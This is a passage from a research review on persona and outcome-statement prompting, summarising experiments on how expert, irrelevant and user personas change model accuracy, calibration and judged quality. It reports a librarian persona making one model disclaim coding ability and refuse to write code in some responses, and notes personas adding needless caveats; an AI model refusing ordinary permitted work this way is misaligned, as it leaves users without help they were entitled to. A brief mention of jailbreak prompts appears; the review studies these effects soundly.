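### Names, colours and degrees of expertise

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a persona ought to do before measuring what it does. They reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models, and several had no control without a persona. From this literature they drew three requirements:

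- An expert in the subject of the task should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
- Details that have no bearing on the task, such as a name, should make no difference.
- Details that do bear on it, such as education, should change performance in the expected direction.

The measure for the first requirement is accuracy with the expert persona minus accuracy without it. The second uses the same difference for whichever irrelevant persona does worst. The third uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of personas in which the one expected to do better did so, minus the number in which it did worse, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one.

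They applied these measures to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions covering factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Some expert personas, such as "expert in biology", stayed the same for the whole task. For others, a separate model read each question and named a suitable expert at one of three levels of specificity, for example an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

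Expert personas met the first requirement in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The requirement is lenient, because a persona that makes no difference meets it. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results. Experts chosen to suit the question never made its answers significantly worse, and those at the middle level of specialization made them significantly better in 37% of tasks. Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse in 22% of tasks when it played the narrowest kind of expert, and it improved in half as many.

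Averaged over all models and tasks, the narrower expert personas produced a significant gain, while broad and fixed ones didn't. Each step up in specialization added 0.8 percentage points, each step up in education 0.7, and each step closer to the right field 0.2. Basil and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect effects of this size, so the two studies don't really conflict.

The small gain from specialization fits the simulator account, on which a specific description is better evidence of a capable author than a general claim of expertise. A simpler explanation is that the narrow personas worked as hints, since they came from a model that had read the question. Telling a model that it is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" also tells it that the problem involves the ceiling function. Testing the prompt "This question concerns the ceiling function", with no mention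 of an expert, could separate the two explanations, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't include such a prompt.

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more than expertise raised it. The prompts gave the model one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. The worst of these significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, nearly always downward, and the largest losses were almost 30 points. Part of this effect comes from measuring the worst case, because even if the names had no effect, the lowest-scoring of the twelve would usually fall below the baseline by chance. The scoring also looked for answers in an expected format, so a correct reply in a different format could count as wrong. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones.

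A person's favourite colour has no plausible connection with their skill at algebra. On the simulator account, mentioning it in a prompt might still matter, because solutions to algebra problems rarely open with a favourite colour, so the mention makes a different sort of text more likely. It could also just distract the model. Either way, an elaborate biography adds many such details to an expert persona, and any one of them may reduce accuracy more than the stated expertise improves it.

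Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by telling the model that irrelevant details shouldn't affect its answers, by having it answer without a persona first and then revise, and by combining the two. All three methods protected models with 70 billion parameters or more but tended to make smaller ones worse.

### Code that either runs or fails

Multiple-choice exams are very different from the coding agent's task of writing a patch. Programming tests are more similar, and researchers can check the results by running the code.

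Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave 12 programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI. They recorded their hypotheses and analysis rules in an externally signed document at least 24 hours before the main run, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Each model did every task five times under each of four prompts. One prompt had no persona. The other three were biographies, each several paragraphs long, of Maya, a thorough senior engineer; Ron, a startup engineer who likes minimal code; and Linnea, a research librarian. None gave instructions about how to write code.

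| Persona | Opus 4.8, share of tests passed | GPT-5.5, share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea, research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Neither engineer persona did better than no persona. But the baselines were already 0.92 and 0.97, which left almost no room to improve, and Salomon and colleagues say their design couldn't have detected a gain. Harder tasks might give a different result.

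Scores had plenty of room to fall, and the librarian biography lowered Opus's a lot. In 55 of 60 responses, Opus included a disclaimer in character, for example that it was a librarian and not a software developer. In 12 of the 60 it wrote no code, so those responses passed no tests. The other 48 passed 84% of their tests on average, which means about three quarters of the loss came from refusals rather than from worse code. Given the same biography, GPT-5.5 never mentioned being a librarian and wrote the code.

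*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested personas that described the user instead of the model. The prompts told the model that it was helping a developer of a certain nationality, gender and level of experience, and asked it to solve programming-contest problems. Over more than 35,000 programs, these descriptions lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 1.54 percentage points. All 18 personas raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, by 3.4% to 5.7%. Security flaws showed no consistent pattern.

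Descriptions of a junior developer and a senior one both improved GPT-OSS's accuracy, though neither described the model's own skill. If a team had tried only "You are an expert programmer" on that model and seen accuracy rise by 4%, they would naturally have credited the expertise. A test of an expert persona therefore needs to compare it with another persona of similar length, as well as with no persona.

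### Why it is easier to lose accuracy than to gain it

Across these experiments, personas lower accuracy more often, and by more, than they raise it. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how lopsided the effect can be. It tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from 2024, on 500 competition mathematics problems under 16 personas, including scientific experts, people with different levels of education, and people in various jobs. The study also includes versions of the model trained further by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and training makes correct ones more likely.

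| Version of the model | Worst persona | Average persona | Best persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 28.6% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| After training on checked answers | 34.0% | 46.8% | 49.6% |
| Same training, with varied personas in the prompts | 41.0% | 47.1% | 48.6% |

In the original assistant, the best persona was 3.5 points above the average and the worst was 13.9 below it. On easy programming problems, though, the best persona was further from the average than the worst. Oh and colleagues also report that expert personas were often the best of the seven prompts they tried on other models. But four of those prompts used mathematical experts and only one had no persona, so if those five were equally good, an expert would still come first among them four times in five.

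The simulator account can explain this imbalance without any special assumption. In the earlier example, post-training has raised the share of expert authors to 95%, and the assistant's accuracy is 87%. Suppose that a very strong label multiplies the odds of an expert author by 20, from 19 to 1 up to 380 to 1. Accuracy then rises 3 points, to 90%. An equally strong label in the other direction divides the odds by 20, which leaves experts as slightly less than half of the authors, and accuracy drops 28 points, to 59%. The loss is much larger than the gain because the model was already simulating an expert nearly all the time. An experiment with a margin of six or seven points would detect only the loss.

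On this explanation, the expert label is redundant rather than ignored. It could also fail to help for two other reasons. The label may be weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues found only a tiny gain from matching the occupation to the subject, which suggests that this is true at least of one-line labels. Or the model may already be answering as well as it can, so a label can't select a better author. The persona effect faded where Vicuna was close to guessing, which supports this second reason for subjects the model didn't know, but this reason can't fully explain the results for other subjects. Basil and colleagues saw personas raise accuracy a great deal on some questions and lower it on others, which suggests that the models sometimes had the answer and didn't give it. But with 25 tries per question, chance alone produces some large changes, and they found no persona that consistently raised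 accuracy.

A simpler explanation than simulated authors is that assistants have learned to follow instructions, and "You are a young child who sometimes mixes things up" is close to an instruction to make mistakes. A model can follow that instruction, but not one to know more chemistry. This explains the toddler result well, and perhaps the librarian result, but not the drop in accuracy from mentioning a favourite colour, which can't reasonably be read as a request for worse algebra.

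How far the imbalance reaches depends on how a developer trained the model. Oh and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account for training on checked answers with varied personas in the prompts. In their idealized version, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor under every persona. If m is the chance of a correct answer before training and k is the factor, the chance afterwards is

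km / (km + 1 − m)

Suppose one persona gives the right answer 50% of the time and another 30%. If k is 10, their accuracies rise to 91% and 81%. The weaker persona gains more, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, and a larger k would shrink it further. In the experiment, this kind of training narrowed the gap between the best and worst personas from 17.4 points to 7.6. Ordinary training on checked answers, without personas in the prompts, narrowed it only to 15.6, and on easy programming problems it widened the gap slightly. Newer assistants have had much more training on checked answers than Llama 3.1, which may be one reason the librarian had so little effect on GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 4.8, also a recent model, responded strongly, so an assistant's strength isn't enough to predict how a persona will affect it.

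The results support the news-management position in one respect. It predicted that an expert persona would leave accuracy unchanged wherever the model lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, and expert personas mostly have. The drop in accuracy under ignorant personas, such as a toddler, is also compatible with the position. A wrong answer is a sign of an ignorant author, just as a confident tone is a sign of a competent one, and every model can write a wrong answer. But the drop rules out the simpler view that personas affect only manner, because the toddler persona also changes which answers the model chooses.

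The simulator account predicted the losses more directly than its rival did, and it better explains the refusals by mismatched experts and the librarian. Its proponents hoped that "world-class expert" would bring out a better scientist. That has mostly not happened in current assistants, though they had reason to expect the failure once post-training had set a competent default. The third position makes no prediction about accuracy, but it implies that someone who types an expert persona to get more accurate answers is simply betting that the persona will cause them, and on this evidence that is usually a poor bet.

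None of these experiments tests the simulator account's prediction that labels should help base models more than assistants, because every model in them had been through post-training. Even the model that Oh and colleagues call their "base" is the instruction-following version of Llama. The closest evidence is the masterful French translator prompt for GPT-3, where the praise added little or nothing. In *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that people assumed personas would help early models but that "it matters less today". That may be true, but the controlled tests on assistants from 2022 to 2024 found hardly any benefit either. To find out whether post-training removed the benefit or there was little to remove, researchers would need to give a base model and the assistant made from it the same hard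 questions, with and without the label.

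## Do expert personas make answers only look better?

An expert persona may make answers sound more expert even if it seldom makes them more accurate. The news-management position predicts this. In the archive example, describing the answer as right raised the share of confident answers from 42% to 56% even when the model had no additional information. To test the prediction, researchers have to measure both how good an answer is and how good it seems on the same questions, but most studies have measured only one or used different questions for each.

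### Higher ratings and lower exam scores

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason report results that look like the predicted pattern. They tested six small open models under twelve personas, each written at three lengths, from a label of about 5 tokens to a description of about 150. Eight of the personas were experts matched to the categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests ranging from writing to mathematics. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 10. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

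With the matching expert persona, ratings rose in five of the eight categories: writing, role play, reasoning (by 0.40), extracting information from a text (0.65), and science and engineering (0.60). Ratings fell in mathematics (by 0.10), the humanities (0.20) and coding (0.65). Accuracy on MMLU dropped from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts during its original training on text, and learns to follow a requested format or tone during post-training. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. If so, a longer persona should help more on tasks that depend on format or tone and hurt more on tasks that depend on knowledge, and their results mostly fit this.

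Two of their examples show both effects. A model asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback wrote two vague sentences and scored 7. With the writer persona, it added a subject line and asked about three specific points, and scored 9. Most people would call that a better email, since features like these are most of what makes an email good. In the other example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36 and scored 9. With the mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one, and scored 1.5. The longer versions of that persona describe a mathematician who values accuracy above all and double-checks every calculation.

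The average results differ greatly between models:

| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, matching expert | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

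The count of five categories out of eight appears to describe Qwen2.5-7B, whose average rating barely moved. Llama's ratings rose in four categories, and Mistral's fell in all eight. Each category has only ten questions, and the margins of error are often about half a point, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Llama's huge loss on MMLU may come partly from the scoring method. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, rather than having it write an answer. In the social sciences, Llama fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Losing some factual knowledge wouldn't lower the score that far, but the persona might have done so by pushing the model towards one letter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose nine models included much larger ones, mostly found no change or a gain, so losses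 on this scale aren't typical.

The harm also depended little on the persona's expertise. Llama's average over all twelve personas was 49.1%, close to its score with matching experts. In the two R1 models, which developers had trained on a reasoning model's output, every persona, whatever its field, raised ratings for reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues attribute that gain to the longer prompt.

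A persona that only added signs of success would raise ratings without changing exam scores. In this experiment, exam scores fell for all five models in the table, while average ratings rose for only two. The ratings and exam scores come from different questions, so comparing them can't show whether any particular answer looked better than it was.

One persona that wasn't a subject expert, a "safety monitor", made the model refuse more jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety training. The longest version of the persona raised the refusal rate on 79 such prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%, and the short label achieved about half that gain. As with the email, success here mostly means writing the right kind of text.

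### More depth, less clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, rated several qualities of the same answers separately. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question under four conditions:

- with no role;
- with a general expert prompt, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist";
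- with a role description that a search program had matched to the question;
- with a role description that a second model, Gemini Flash, had picked from the search program's shortlist.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
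| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Role from search | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role from search and Gemini | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The overall scores hardly differ because the gains in depth and the losses in clarity cancel out. The answers showed more signs of expertise, but the judge rated their accuracy the same or slightly lower, which is closer to what the news-management position predicts. They were also harder to read, so "looks better" isn't quite the right description.

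The effect of a role depended on the type of question. About three quarters of the questions asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. On these, the role Gemini picked scored highest overall, at 4.40 against 4.38 with no role. On questions that asked for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, the prompt with no role did best, at 4.44 against 4.32. Roles helped most in medicine and psychology, while the prompt with no role came first in the other four fields.

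Xiao and colleagues found that the role descriptions made answers longer, with more specialist terms and more caveats. A persona therefore doesn't always make a model bolder. Doctors often hedge, so a model that copies their manner will hedge too. This caution may be useful in an answer about chest pain but is mostly clutter in one about inflation.

Some of the effect is the model following instructions, because the researchers wrote the role descriptions to encourage professional terminology. The general expert prompt is a cleaner test of the persona itself. It raised depth by 0.19, lowered clarity by 0.18 and slightly lowered safety, but didn't change accuracy. The improvement in safety therefore came from the detailed role descriptions.

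### What the judge is rewarding

A higher depth score could mean that the answer contains something useful, such as a warning sign to watch for, or that the judge, Claude Haiku, gave credit for jargon. If the expert tone alone had inflated Haiku's scores, the accuracy scores should have risen too, and they didn't. But the study had no answer key, so the accuracy scores also rest only on Haiku's judgment.

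Hu and colleagues found that Mistral overrated answers it had written as a mathematician. They were building PRISM, which trains a model to write as its personas would, but only for requests where this improves the answer. To find those requests, they had the model score its own answers. When Mistral scored answers one at a time, it scored the mathematician's version higher in 68 of 100 cases. But on MT-Bench, a larger judge model rated Mistral's mathematics answers 9.05 without that persona and 6.10 with it. The researchers concluded that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were correct. The two judges scored different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement.

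Hu and colleagues showed the judge both answers together, then again in the opposite order, and counted a win for the persona only if it won both times. This stops a preference for the first or second position from producing a win, but a judge that consistently prefers longer answers would still pick the longer one in either order. In explaining the gain in science, they also say that the persona "does not add new factual knowledge" but leads the model towards the structured format that the judge expects.

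Judges don't always favour a confident tone, though. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added words of certainty or doubt to answers and had five language models judge them. The wording affected all five, but it affected stronger judges less. In a test of how well answers followed instructions, the judges preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording, so a persona that made a model more emphatic could lower its rating.

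Replacing the judge with people doesn't solve the problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answer depended on how the answer expressed uncertainty and how long its explanation was. Personas changed both in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

### Stated confidence

Researchers can check confidence without a judge if the model gives it as a number. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure, and similarly for other percentages. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

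expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A score of zero is perfect.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto reported in 2023 that expressions of certainty in a prompt made answers less accurate. This counts against the idea that a confident prompt will produce expert answers, but it fits the simulator account, in which a phrase helps only if it has usually accompanied good answers.

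*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared the prompts "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT" and found minimal differences in stated confidence, accuracy and calibration. Without either instruction, the models mostly gave confidence levels between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, as people tend to. The word "confident" could not have raised these levels much, though "cautious" could have lowered them.

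A later experiment seems at first to confirm the news-management prediction. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions in groups of ten. They had the models play an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person and estimate how many of the ten they would answer correctly. The models gave higher estimates when playing an expert, but their accuracy was about the same in all three roles.

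The wording of the prompts undermines this reading, however. When the researchers measured accuracy, they told the model "You are" an expert or a layman. When they measured confidence, they described a person called A, who was an expert or a layman, and asked how many questions A could answer. Experts do answer more questions than laymen, so the models' estimates were sensible and don't show that playing an expert makes a model surer of its own answers.

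In another part of the study, Xu and colleagues used "you" for both measurements, with personas that specified race, gender and age. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores for every group, by amounts that differed by group, while their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less between groups. So a persona can change a model's stated confidence with little effect on its accuracy, though these personas did not mention expertise.

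Even without a persona, a model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how researchers ask for it. GPT-4o answered 38.9% of the graduate-level chemistry questions correctly. It estimated its score at 69.4% when it gave the estimate along with its answers, and at 51.1% when it gave the estimate separately, without answering. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma became more confident in an answer once it could see that the answer was its own. If an experiment asked for confidence one way with a persona and another way without one, researchers could easily mistake this effect for the persona's.

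Current models also differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this as a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had rates of 4%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

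These rates were measured without an expert persona. They suggest that the same persona could have opposite effects on different models. A Gemini model that already declines almost every question it can't answer correctly can't become much more cautious, but a persona who is supposed to know everything might push it into guessing. A model that usually guesses might guess less if the persona is an expert who admits ignorance. Basil and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more often when its persona was an expert in the wrong field. Repeating the AA-Omniscience test with and without an expert in the right field would show how personas affect guessing on questions the expert should be able to answer.

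### An experiment that would separate looks from substance

A proper test would use questions with known answers and three prompts: no persona, an expert persona, and a persona of similar length that claims no expertise. After each answer, the model would be asked, in the same words each time, to state its confidence. The researchers would score correctness against an answer key and have readers who hadn't seen the key rate the answers' quality. Some questions should depend on a document the model has never seen, so that any rise in confidence on them would be unjustified.

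To find out whether readers were rewarding content or wording, an editor would next rewrite the persona's answers in the plain style of the ordinary ones, keeping every fact, recommendation and warning. If readers gave the ordinary answers 6.0 on average, the persona's answers 7.0, and the rewritten versions 6.2, then 0.2 of the one-point gain would come from content and 0.8 from wording. Wording can also help readers find or understand what they need, so the researchers should check what readers do with the answers as well.

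None of the studies so far meets these conditions. Hu and colleagues measured knowledge on one set of questions and rated quality on another, Xiao and colleagues had no answer key, and Xu and colleagues asked how well somebody else would do. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical models, comes closest. It measured accuracy and calibration on the same patients with and without a persona.

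Five models decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care, for 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. One-sentence personas, such as an emergency physician or an emergency nurse, raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points and cut calibration error by a similar amount. On the routine cases, they lowered accuracy by around 10 points and made calibration worse.

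A 20-point gain in accuracy is far more than a change of tone, but much of it could come from a shift towards emergency care. The medical personas made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points. Suppose a model can't tell patients apart and sends 60% of them to the emergency department at random. If a persona raises that to 80%, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% among patients who all need emergency care, and falls from at most 40% to at most 20% among patients who all need routine care. The model is more cautious but no better at telling who is in danger. Calibration can improve too, because a model that puts a higher probability on "emergency" will look well calibrated wherever most cases are emergencies.

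The persona may still have helped the models distinguish urgent patients from routine ones. Researchers could test this by comparing how often each model sends each group to the emergency department with and without the persona. If the persona raises both rates by about the same amount, it has only made the model more cautious. Abdullahi and colleagues calculated the calibration figures from the probabilities the models gave to the three options, so the figures show how strongly a model favoured its choice, which may differ from how sure it would sound to a patient.

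Telling a model to act as a "cautious" physician didn't reliably make it more cautious. HuatuoGPT-72B chose emergency care for 72% of patients as a "cautious" physician and 69% as a "bold" one, but MedGemma-27B chose it for 85% as a cautious physician and 87% as a bold one.

Abdullahi and colleagues also had three language models rank the written reasoning without seeing the correct answers. These judges preferred the medical personas on emergency cases, but preferred them less or not at all on routine ones. The rankings therefore followed accuracy to some extent, which counts against the idea that the personas only impressed the judges. But the judges seldom agreed on individual cases, and two of them were among the models being tested.

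Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers without knowing which persona had written them. In half of the pairs, all the judges had preferred the medical persona, and in the other half, they had all preferred the other persona. On questions about patient safety, the clinicians chose the medical persona in 77.5% of the comparisons where they felt at least 50% confident. If they had always agreed with the judges, the figure would have been near 50%, unless the confidence cut-off removed far more pairs of one kind than the other. The clinicians seem to have valued something in the medical answers that the judges missed. They reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the reasoning behind the triage decisions.

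The clinicians co-wrote the study, and the researchers calculated their agreement from only 16 responses. But a clinician who prefers an answer on safety grounds is probably responding to more than its tone. A more direct test would give the answers to patients and record whether those with dangerous symptoms seek help and the others stay at home.

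## Does stating that the answer is correct or the task succeeded help?

Outcome statements describe the answer instead of its author, and their effect depends heavily on how the model learned the words. Developers can use a fixed rule to put a label such as "good" in front of some training text, so that the model learns what kind of text the label goes with. A user who types "The following answer is correct" follows no such rule, and neither did the people whose writing the model learned from.

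### Labels learned in training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small language models on text with labels of this sort. In one experiment, a program scored every sentence for offensiveness, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it, depending on the score. After training, they started each new text with the "good" marker. The model's writing had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. The same method reduced leaks of personal information and violations of Python's style rules.

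The markers worked less well when the researchers introduced them later in training. On leaks of personal information, where lower is better, the model scored 0.0013 with markers from the start of training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. A sentence in a user's prompt comes even later, after training has ended.

Each of these labels describes something a reader can find in the text itself. A reader can recognize an insult, for example, without checking any outside facts. As with the prize-winning poem, text that has the features of good text usually is good. The Python labels show the limits of this. They marked code that followed the official style guide, and the model learned to write tidier code. But it did worse than the model without labels on HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose solutions a computer checks by running them. If the labels came from human ratings,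 "good" would similarly mean "raters liked this", which is close to being correct in some fields and far from it in others.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website, a label that already exists for most web pages, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained without site names needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

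They next put site names in front of test questions, without any worked examples:

| Test | No site | 4chan | Factmonster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

4chan is a message board with a reputation for offensive posts, and Factmonster is a trivia site. On three of the four tests, the good label raised accuracy by more than the bad one lowered it, the reverse of the usual pattern for expert personas. The simulator account can explain the difference. Nobody had post-trained this model to be a helpful expert, so by default it imitated a mixture of everything on the web, which left room for a good label to raise its accuracy.

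The label had to be one the model had learned. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable site for each of the ten tests, such as a quiz site for OpenBookQA, and gave the same names to the model trained with site names and to the ordinary one, this time with five worked examples. The average rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with site names, but only from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary one. Few studies compare the same words with and without training that gave them a meaning. The half-point gain is small, however, and comes from a single training run of each model.

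Part of the benefit may come from telling the model what sort of text to write. On CommonsenseQA, five worked examples raised the label-trained model from 54.7% to 63.8%, and the name Factmonster alone produced about two thirds of that gain. Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompts probably worked similarly.

A phrase that a model wasn't specifically trained to respond to can still have some effect if people have used it consistently. Starting a text with Wikipedia's address made even the ordinary model less toxic, though the effect was larger in the model that had been trained with site names. In ordinary web text, that address probably appears alongside sober prose, but "this answer is correct" is not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

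### A label that says only "good"

A site's name carries much more information about topic, format and likely readers than most outcome statements do. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several labels in models with 1.5 billion parameters. One label was the page's full web address, another gave its topic and format, and a third was a quality score from 0 to 5, assigned by a program, for how educational the page was.

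Only the web address made training faster. After training, Fan and colleagues gave each model a favourable label along with the test questions. "Quality Score: 5", the label closest to an outcome statement, raised the average from 46.6% to 47.0%. A model trained without labels scored 46.7%. A matching topic label added 0.8 points to its own model's score, twice the gain from the top quality score. Naming the subject therefore seems to have helped at least as much as calling the text excellent, although all these differences are small and the researchers picked the topic labels by hand to suit each test.

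*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores could speed up training if they were fine-grained enough, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. A plain "good" is as coarse as a label can be, and it applies to both cookery writing and algebra, so it does little to narrow down what comes next. Labels can also interfere with one another. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with both web addresses and quality scores did slightly worse than one trained with no labels.

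Results for web addresses aren't fully settled either. Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the improvement that Gao and colleagues reported for their exact procedure, perhaps because the two groups used different training text and testing programs. Fan and colleagues' own version of the method did help, but only when the prompt included five worked examples.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, suggest why the length of the prompt matters. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and trained some models with labels identifying the grammar behind each string, then had the models complete new strings without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols,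 both succeeded about 82% of the time. The model trained with labels had learned to rely on being told the grammar and was poor at working it out from a short sample.

Predictions of the next symbol improved only when the label was supplied at the time of use. A learned label is therefore useful mainly to people who know it exists and supply it. Users of commercial assistants seldom know which labels, if any, a company put in its training text.

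Software can also strengthen a label's influence. Fan and colleagues did this by choosing each token x with probability proportional to

P(x) × (P(x | label) / P(x))^γ

where a γ of 0 ignores the label, 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger value exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. They used 1.5 to steer a model's continuations of texts about health and history. If the label states success, Bayes' rule makes the fraction proportional to the news value of x, so the method raises news value to the power γ.

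Giving a label more weight strengthens both the causes and the signs of success. In the earlier example of the quick patch and the rewrite, ordinary conditioning on success produces the rewrite 25% of the time. If we treat the choice of repair as a single token, a γ of 2 raises this to 50% and a γ of 3 to 75%. This is a real improvement because the rewrite works more often. In the archive of experts and novices, though, a γ of 2 raises the share of confident answers from 56% to 69%, but a model without the experts' document is right no more often than before.

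### Buggy code and a request for correct code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, reports an early test of whether a sentence in the prompt could get a model to write better code. The researchers gave Codex problems from HumanEval, each preceded by three solved examples. In some prompts the three solutions were correct, and in others each contained a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early.

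Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Some prompts included a comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. This helped a little but didn't close the gap.

Although the comment was an instruction rather than a statement of success, it shows that one sentence may count for little against other evidence in the prompt. On the simulator account, three buggy functions are strong evidence of a careless programmer. Asking for correct code does little to offset that evidence, because careless programmers want correct code too. The researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs had simply confused the model, because the public code it trained on is full of similar mistakes. As one remedy, they proposed labeling the training code by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label, so that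 the request would use a label the model had learned.

A bug in the function that a model has to finish does more damage. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small code models completed 41.1% to 54.9% of functions correctly when the opening lines were sound, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when those lines contained a potential bug. Deleting the opening lines raised this to 3.9% to 9.3%. In some cases the models wrote the same continuation as they would have without the bug. In others they seemed to react to the bug but couldn't work around it, and a statement of success would not have helped them do so.

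### "To be sure we have the right answer"

An automatic search found a prompt that mentions success and improves accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used one language model to propose prompts and then scored them. The highest-scoring prompt for arithmetic problems was an instruction to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer".

Researchers already knew that "Let's think step by step" helps by itself, so the two effects can be separated:

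| Test | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Search's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 43.0% |

About 95% of the total gain on MultiArith and 93% on GSM8K came with the step-by-step instruction. The prompt found by the search added only two or three points. Even those may not come from its ending, which mentions a right answer, because the prompt also replaced "think" with "work this out" and the paper doesn't test the ending separately. The ending is also closer to an instruction to be careful than to a claim of success, since it presents the right answer as a goal of the work.

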